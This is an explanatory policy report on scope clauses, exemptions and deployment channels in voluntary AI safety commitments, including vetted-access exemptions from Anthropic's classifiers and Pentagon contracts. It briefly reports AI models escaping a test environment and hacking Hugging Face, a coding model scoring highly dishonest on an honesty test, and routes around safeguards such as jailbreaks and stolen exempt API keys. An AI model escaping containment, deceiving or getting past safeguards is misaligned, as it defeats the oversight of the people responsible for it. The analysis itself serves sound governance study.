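# Exemptions and third-party deployment channels in voluntary AI safety commitments

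## What voluntary AI safety commitments promise and whom they bind

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, about how it will develop or release AI. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have been making such promises since 2023. They typically promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Most risk management in the field still rests on such promises, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

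A company can abandon a voluntary promise. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* cites Google, which promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons or surveillance and formally dropped the promise in 2025. The essay explains that voluntary promises can still acquire legal weight, because courts in negligence cases look at what comparable companies normally do. A precaution that most developers have adopted can therefore become the standard of reasonable care. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted at length in the research non-profit METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework for severe risks and comply with it. The developer still writes the framework, so an exception in its text presumably also limits what the state can enforce.

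### Three kinds of document

A joint pledge is a text that several companies agree to together, normally at a government's invitation. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, reviews the pledge that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies made another at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and several signed an agreement with President Donald Trump in 2026 to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Joint pledges tend to be short and general because rivals with different business models have to accept every line.

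A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since published one. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. All 12 frameworks that METR compared include safeguards on deployment, but only nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

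A usage policy is the set of rules that a provider imposes on its customers. The customer promises to follow the rules, and the provider's role is to enforce them.

It matters which document covers a given risk, because a threshold in a safety framework can hold back a release, while a usage rule takes effect only once customers have the model. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it chose to handle the risk of AI persuasion elsewhere, partly through limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A company can also be pressed to change one document but not the other. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. The same day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth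 gave the company until the end of the week to relax its usage policies, under which it refused domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal uses. Readers who think of "Anthropic's safety policy" as a single document could easily confuse the two events.

### The questions a commitment has to answer

To find out whether a promise covers a particular release, a reader needs to learn from its text whom it binds, which models it covers, which event triggers the duty, which risks count, what the company must then do, what exceptions exist, and who decides whether any of this applies. The first four items make up the scope clause.

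Small differences in wording can determine which models a commitment covers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. A model used solely by Anthropic's own staff is included only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, significantly beyond those in earlier reports. Coverage therefore depends on what counts as public deployment and, for internal models, on Anthropic's own judgement of the risks.

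Commitments also differ in what triggers them. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model with "High" cybersecurity capability is deployed externally, and safeguards against misalignment before it is deployed internally at large scale, according to the extract in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. At the higher "Critical" level, the duty starts during development. OpenAI had to apply that rule to Astra, an upcoming model, in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not classified Astra as Critical but could not rule the level out, so it paused all Astra work that did not meet its tightened security requirements. A commitment that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger is much stronger than one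 that applies only after the company confirms it. OpenAI has since announced that it is rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so this wording may not last.

Companies nearly always make the decisions under their own commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Most rivals have less structure than this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks and found a median of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

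### The Seoul commitments, question by question

The broadest joint pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. METR counts four more that joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, contains eight numbered commitments, a preamble and a definition of frontier AI.

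| Question | Answer in the Seoul text |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The organisations on the list of signatories; no mention of affiliates, partners or distributors |
| Which models? | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| Which event? | Deployment, and "as appropriate" the period before and during training |
| Which risks? | Severe risks, measured against thresholds that each company sets |
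| Which actions? | Assess and reduce the risks, publish a safety framework, and in the extreme neither develop nor deploy |
| Which exceptions? | Some details may stay unpublished; companies may change their approach if they explain why |
| Who decides? | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" |

The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlighted the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its maker cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. How strict this promise is depends on where the thresholds are set, and a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop developing or deploying a model.

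The gaps in the scope clause matter more for deployment channels. Signatories commit to develop and deploy "their" frontier models responsibly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed, and all three run cloud platforms that sell access to other developers' models. It is unclear whether a model that a signatory hosts for someone else counts as one of "its" models, and the text does not define "deploy". Companies should consider the context of deployment when they assess risks, so a careful signatory would assess its cloud and partner routes separately, but it has no duty to obtain the same safeguards from whoever runs those routes. The promise of robust security controls covers only "unreleased model weights", so it no longer applies once a company publishes the weights. This was hardly an oversight, since Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute both signed as publishers of open models,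 and the Institute's chief executive used the UK government press release to restate its commitment to open-sourcing its language models.

Commitment VII contains the only express exception to a specific duty. Companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". These terms leave room for judgement, and the company itself weighs its commercial secrets against the public's interest. The main duty uses the word "will", but the provision on confidential sharing uses only "should", and no signatory has to name the trusted actors or list what it withheld. *What information should be shared with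 whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question that the clause leaves open.

Signatories have complied unevenly with their simplest duty, which was to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

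### One model, seven channels

A deployment channel is a route by which people get to use a model. Suppose a developer trains a model and promises to block requests for help with biological weapons and to watch for users who keep making them. Whether the developer can keep that promise depends on who sets the terms of use, who runs the safeguards, and who can see what people do with the model, all of which vary by channel.

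In its own app, the developer fills all three roles. It writes the terms that users accept, uses filters to check each question and answer, and can suspend accounts.

The developer's API lets another company's software send requests to the model. The developer still sets the terms for that business customer and can filter every request, because the model runs on servers the developer controls. But the customer writes the terms for its own users, and the developer may be unable to tell whether the requests from the customer's account came from one person or ten thousand.

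On a cloud platform, a large hosting company offers the developer's model alongside many others. The customer's main contract is with the host, and the developer's usage policy binds the customer only if the host's terms include it. Either the host or the developer might run the filters, depending on how they have divided the work. The host has the records of use, and its agreement with the developer determines what the developer can see.

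A developer's model can also reach users through a partner's product. The partner is a separate company with a contractual right to offer the model, often inside an assistant that carries the partner's brand. The partner sets the terms, may add or adjust safeguards, and deals with the users, who may not know whose model they are using.

A reseller buys access and sells it on, usually adding another contract but no technology. The developer's rules apply to the final customer only through a flow-down clause, which requires the reseller to accept the developer's duties and pass them on. If the reseller pools its customers behind one account, the developer cannot tell them apart.

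On a government network, the model may run on machines that outsiders cannot access. The government and the supplier negotiate the terms of use, which can differ from the public usage policy. The agency or its contractor operates the system, and the developer may not see any of the work if it is secret.

Once a model's weights are downloaded, the developer has little control over them beyond the licence. Anyone with a copy can run it on private hardware, retrain it and remove its refusals. They decide whether to use any filters, and the developer cannot see how they use the model.

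Companies' own documents fit the first two channels best. When Anthropic outlined its planned safeguards in October 2024, it gave its own app and API as the examples of general access that would get the standard protections. Its current policy has one provision relevant to the other channels, which is that the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring of frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, so anyone tracing a model through the seven channels should ask which settings are excluded.

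### When an exemption is justified

An exemption is a stated exception that removes a model, customer, risk or situation from a commitment that would otherwise apply. Exemptions can serve legitimate purposes. A biosecurity laboratory cannot test a model's dangerous knowledge if the model refuses every question about pathogens, and a company that had to scrutinize its weakest models as closely as its strongest would have less time for the strongest.

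An exemption is good if the risk that motivated the promise is absent where the exemption applies. That is a high bar, so in practice the question is often whether some other control has reduced the risk to a similarly low level.

Anthropic's policy allows trusted users to be exempted from its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The filters exist because an anonymous member of the public might want to build a weapon. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, and called this vetting a "compensating control" for the loosened safeguards. Checking a laboratory in this way removes most of the risk that the filters address. A stolen password or a dishonest employee could still lead to misuse, which is a reason to keep monitoring the account after the filters are removed. Exempting a customer because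 it spends a lot of money would leave the original risk unchanged.

A second kind of exemption depends on what people can already get elsewhere. In an example framework for developers, METR (2025) drops one requirement for models that are less capable than some available open-weight model. Someone who wants the capability can download the better model, so the exempt one adds little danger. This argument holds only if the open-weight model is better at the specific dangerous task, and an overall ranking of models is not enough to establish that.

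The publishing exception in the Seoul text is harder to justify. Companies promised transparency because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether they were keeping their word. Withholding information leaves that problem in place, even when the information is commercially sensitive or would help an attacker, unless somebody competent and independent sees it instead. The exception is therefore only as good as the confidential sharing that goes with it, which the signatories promised only "as appropriate".

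## Models, releases and risks that a commitment leaves out

The White House commitments of 2023 exist in two versions with different scope clauses. In the July version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company well behind the leaders could sign this version and never release a model that it covers. In the September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which was for a second group of signatories, each new model is compared with the company's own most advanced one.

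### How the two clauses sort the same releases

Suppose a single number could measure overall capability. Companies A, B and C sign when their best models score 80, 70 and 40, and then make seven releases in this order.

| Release | Score | Best released model anywhere | Company's own best | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B's new model | 78 | 80 | 70 | Out | In scope |
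| 2. A's new flagship | 85 | 80 | 80 | In scope | In scope |
| 3. C's new model | 60 | 85 | 40 | Out | In scope |
| 4. A's small, cheap model | 83 | 85 | 85 | Out | Out |
| 5. B's next model | 88 | 85 | 78 | In scope | In scope |
| 6. A's next flagship | 87 | 88 | 85 | Out | In scope |
| 7. A's weaker public version of an internal model | 92 | 88 | 95 (unreleased) | In scope | Out |

The July wording covers three of the seven, and the September wording covers five. A's flagship at 87 is exempt from the July clause only because B reached 88 first, so A's duties depend on a rival's launch date. The September clause removes that dependence but requires C to test a model far weaker than those already on the market.

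How the September clause applies to Release 7 depends on the word "produced". The clause refers to the best model a company has produced, which need not be one it has released. Read literally, the clause imposes no duty when a company keeps its strongest model in-house and releases a slightly weaker one, even a record-breaking one.

If the bar rises with each new model, Release 4 falls outside both clauses, even though it outperforms every model that existed when A signed. But the July clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of the "current" frontier, so a reader could also take the bar as fixed in July 2023. It would then stay at 80, and every release except the first and third would be in scope. The text supports either reading, and the difference between them grows every year.

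No one defined "overall more powerful" either. Suppose a new model scores 90 in coding and 60 in biology, while the best existing model scores 75 and 80. With equal weights, the new model averages 75 against 77.5 and is out of scope. If the company, which picks the weights, counts coding double, the new model averages 80 against about 77 and is in scope. An average can also hide the ability that matters most. A new model that scores 95 in biology and 50 in coding averages only 72.5 with equal weights and is also out of scope, even though biological risk is in the first item on the list of dangers that signatories promised to examine.

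Even for models in scope, companies promise red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, only for "major" public releases, and they promise to publish reports only for "significant" ones. Neither version defines these words. The September version adds that red-teaming should be consistent with contractual obligations, so a company's contracts could limit the red-teaming it has promised.

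### Exclusions inside a single duty

Both versions include a promise to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images. The promise excludes content that people can readily tell from reality and content designed to be recognisable as the company's AI output, such as an assistant's default voice. It also does not cover text.

The exclusion for obviously unreal content, such as a cartoon dragon, adds little risk because nobody would mistake it for real. The exclusion for default voices is harder to justify. Regular users will recognize the assistant's voice, but someone who has never used it could mistake it for a person on the telephone. Timing leaves a larger gap, since the duty applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, and the text sets no date for developing it.

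The commitments also include bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Signatories could either set up a bounty for weaknesses such as "unsafe behaviors" or add AI systems to an existing programme. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its trained refusals. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assessed the companies, told Transformer that the wording was so vague that even a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied.

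Companies have a practical reason to cap rewards for jailbreaks, but it hardly justifies paying nothing for the flaws most specific to AI. An ordinary software bug usually has a fix, while jailbreaks may be endless, so a company that paid for each one could spend a lot and learn little. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now lists bug bounties among its possible safeguards, alongside finding and patching jailbreaks, but does not specify what the bounties cover.

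### Risks below the threshold

A safety framework can also leave out a risk by setting a high bar for severity. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

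Requiring that a risk be measurable excludes dangers that nobody knows how to measure, even though they may be just as serious. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in a second tier, called "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop better tests. This tier includes nuclear and radiological risks, partly because the company cannot fully study them without classified information.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has a much lower threshold than the company's voluntary framework, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this threshold but not the voluntary one. The legal document also brings back harmful manipulation, which the voluntary framework leaves to other policies. However, OpenAI says that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation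 better than testing beforehand, so including this risk need not delay a launch.

Companies may not test for a risk even when a commitment lists it. Signatories of the White House commitments promised to give "significant attention" to whether models could copy themselves. Transformer reported in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it instead assessed autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

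### "Experimental" and "preview" releases

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a release. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, though it advertised the model as its most capable yet. On 2 April a spokesperson said that one was "forthcoming", but Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still hadn't published it a week later. They judged that the model almost certainly fell within the White House scope clause.

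Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The company based its explanation on the stage of the release. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) set out a similar rule that each model family would get one detailed report after the series became generally available. A longer report appeared in late June. Under such a rule, a model that stays experimental never gets a full report. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* states that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only".

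In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

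Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text exempts models labelled "preview", and members of the public could use this one. Google could argue more strongly that it was late but had not broken a promise, because neither text sets a deadline for the report. But the critics were right about the purpose of the promise, since a report that arrives months later cannot help people decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

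Some previews do not reveal the developer. For two weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the model was available under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The programmer Simon Willison reported that an OpenAI employee accidentally revealed the connection during the launch broadcast. Until then, users would not have known which company's safety tests to look up.

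Google's 2026 framework partly closes this gap. Google now assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its "first external deployment", which covers any release outside the company. It may skip the assessment for small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, provided its internal reviewers would accept the risk even if the model had reached a dangerous capability level. A preview open to everyone would not qualify for this exemption. However, the framework's disclosure section covers telling governments about serious unmitigated risks and sets no deadline for publishing a model card.

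xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) likewise requires evaluations before "wider deployment" and public release, which leaves early access by a small group less clearly covered. xAI promises only that it will document the results. Its separate web page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, has the broader statement that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models.

Restricting a release can be a precaution against misuse. On 30 September 2026, Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity defenders because it feared misuse of the model's hacking skills, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Labelling a model "experimental" offers no such protection if anyone can use it.

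### Models called "not frontier"

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Nolan reported that the company's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

GPT-4.1 corresponds to release 4 in the invented example, a useful new model that ranks below its maker's best. If the threshold in the July 2023 White House commitment moves as better models are released, OpenAI has a good case that GPT-4.1 was outside the commitment. If the threshold stayed at GPT-4, the model was almost certainly in scope. OpenAI advertised substantial gains even over GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4, with paid graders preferring GPT-4.1's websites 80% of the time.

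Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that such gains made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that cards remained voluntary, but OpenAI had earlier called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

The label is also a poor guide to how well a model resists misuse. Some safety scores for GPT-4.1 were public by the time it reached ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on one academic jailbreak test, behind both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini, but 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. OpenAI had therefore run and published some safety tests, and the dispute was mainly about whether the public should have had a full account at launch.

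The current frameworks of Google and OpenAI use different tests for what they cover. Google counts a model as frontier if its general capabilities "near or exceed" those of other Google models, and the word "near" would probably bring release 4 into scope. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This is a better test than a ranking, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, and OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments". For models under its legal framework, OpenAI also commits to publishing details in system cards or other reports at launch.

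xAI has used a narrower label. Its August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty score of 71.9%. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts xAI's defence that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. That defence is hard to accept. Programmers give coding models access to files and tools, so a dishonest one may have more chances to do damage than a chatbot.

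A company can also skip the card without offering any label. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, then its latest frontier model, without a card and said only that it had run internal evaluations (Nolan, 2025).

### Updates called minor

Developers revise models constantly, so a framework needs a rule for when old tests still apply. Under the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a later version needed a fresh assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

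In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before it answers. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

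Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it, and the extra reasoning time presumably accounts for some of the jump in the score. Even so, users got a large gain in capability while the only public evaluation covered the older model.

Under Google's current rule, from April 2026, a later version of a model needs a full assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A big jump in general performance is no longer enough. Google first screens new versions using their size, benchmark results and sometimes automated danger tests, so its judgement has some evidence behind it.

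OpenAI's framework lists updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains among the releases it covers. Expected gains could be just as dangerous, but the list is only illustrative, so the general rule would still apply to them. Under its legal framework, OpenAI reconsiders the reports on its most capable models every six months. It can leave a report unchanged if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so a delay to that release leaves the old report out of date for longer.

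xAI does a full risk assessment at least once a year and "may" run smaller tests after certain events, including a new version. In practice it can go further. According to xAI, the August 2026 model card for Grok 4.6 reports results for the final deployed version unless it notes otherwise. This matters because OpenAI was criticized in December 2024 for a safety report with benchmark results from a different version than the one it had deployed.

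### Models used only inside the company

The White House commitments to red-team models and publish reports apply to public releases, so they don't cover a model that only employees use. This makes some sense for misuse, because a developer knows its staff and can watch what they do. But a model that evades control can cause harm without any outside user, and employees may give it access to valuable systems.

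Google's framework follows this distinction. Its safeguards against misuse are mandatory only for external deployment, while those against loss of control also apply to "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, but its legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

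A rule that covers internal use can still fail if its trigger is unclear, and it may never apply if the trigger can't be measured. When GPT-5.3-Codex reached High cybersecurity capability in February 2026, OpenAI argued that its rule on misalignment safeguards was ambiguous and applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

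During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made the exemption for internal models much harder to defend. The models were in testing, so a duty that began with deployment, whether internal or external, would have started too late.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other internal runs that used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of its Sol model, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release.

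Those reviews partly meet a recommendation in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Axios, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### The case for thresholds

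A rule without thresholds would cover very many models. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026, about 95 per company, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies had published safety results for the specific model for only 31 of these releases, though they may have tested others privately.

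Thorough testing is slow and expensive. OpenAI's deeper evaluations can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies of biological risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Testing every small translation model this thoroughly would take specialists away from riskier models.

The argument is strongest when the developer already has evidence about a model's likely abilities, as in OpenAI's treatment of distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. If thorough tests found that the original was below the High threshold, a distilled copy ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This presumption does not apply to copies of models above the threshold.

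Thresholds are therefore easiest to defend when developers use a quick test to decide which models get more extensive testing. Google screens new versions in roughly this way and may extend the screening to models behind the frontier. Exempting a model because it is labelled "preview" or "not frontier" saves the same effort but provides no evidence about what the model can do.

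## Exceptions for chosen customers, including governments

Two customers can send the same request to the same model and get different answers because the developer trusts one of them more. This is technically easy to arrange. A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so everyone who uses that version encounters them. But the classifiers that check requests and answers are separate programs, which the developer can switch off for a single account. The developer can also train a special version that refuses less for an important customer. The public commitment doesn't have to change, because the exception is in an account setting or a contract.

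### Vetted users

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers to block help with biological weapons but exempted some trusted users. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), these users need a legitimate business reason, and staff vet each one by hand, checking the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), also from Anthropic, adds that Anthropic must already have a relationship with the customer and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

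The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required Anthropic to show that its other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance" for such exemptions. The company considered that an attacker might exploit an exemption by getting approved as a trusted customer or by stealing a trusted customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's account. It judged this threat unlikely overall because it monitors exempt customers and sets security requirements for them. It also pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

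Anthropic had much better evidence for the classifiers than for the vetting. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic published no comparable test of the vetting, such as having red-teamers pose as a legitimate laboratory. The same report acknowledged that widely known jailbreaks could defeat the trained refusals of most models without such classifiers. Someone with a stolen exempt key would presumably face only the trained refusals until the monitoring detected them.

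### One model under two names

By 2026 Anthropic was selling the exempt version under a separate name. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos as the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The arrangement continues with the current versions, released on 9 November, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes as "the same underlying model".

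Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

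Anthropic deliberately made the filters cautious at first and has since loosened them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If that is right, more precise filters also reduce the need for exemptions, because they block fewer legitimate users.

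Security professionals who still do can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has had three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
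| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The checks get stricter with each tier. An applicant for Defense Access must verify its identity and describe its security work. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also provide proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation, and confirm that it does background checks. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

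These exemptions change only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology filters stay on and the usage policy still applies in full. Extortion remains prohibited in every tier, as do denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Customers may use the access only for their own security unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model directly. Such a product could extend one vetted company's exemption to thousands of unvetted users.

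Anthropic normally retains data from everyone in the programme so that it can detect misuse. But customers already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without any data being kept. They are currently the only customers that can join on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged activity that the programme otherwise requires. These customers get reduced safeguards without the record-keeping that is supposed to compensate for the reduction. Automatic checks may still run, but Anthropic would have much less to examine after an incident.

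Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 to enterprise customers outside the programme through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they are fixed. The product limits what customers can do with the model, which may be enough if they cannot get around those limits.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Liu enrolled in it and also applied to Anthropic's programme. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, that can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

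The main argument for vetted access is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, because to fix a flaw they often have to show that someone could exploit it. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that Anthropic gave about 150 organisations early access to a Mythos preview in April 2026, and that by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so a delay would have used up much of the defenders' head start.

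Organisations outside the programme did not get all the benefits at first, because early partners had signed confidentiality agreements. Anthropic told the partners only in May that they could share the threats they found with others. Becker's Hospital Review notes that US congressman Josh Gottheimer had asked the company to reconsider the agreements. Anthropic replied that the partners had originally wanted the agreements.

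### Government contracts

A government agency can get an exemption the same way a security firm can, but it often wants a broader one that permits uses the public usage policy forbids. The government can also punish a supplier that refuses.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to TechRadar, OpenAI banned all military use until 2024, but the Pentagon could already use its models through Microsoft in 2023.

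The blogger Zvi reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human involved in the decision to kill. Anthropic also built Claude Gov, a version for classified networks that handled secret material better than the public model. According to Zvi, Claude Gov still had trained refusals and classifiers, so Anthropic adapted the model for a government without giving up its limits. Zvi drew partly on private sources and had not seen the contract.

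In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), defence officials argued that military operations take place in grey zones where a supplier's conditions are unrealistic. Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions.

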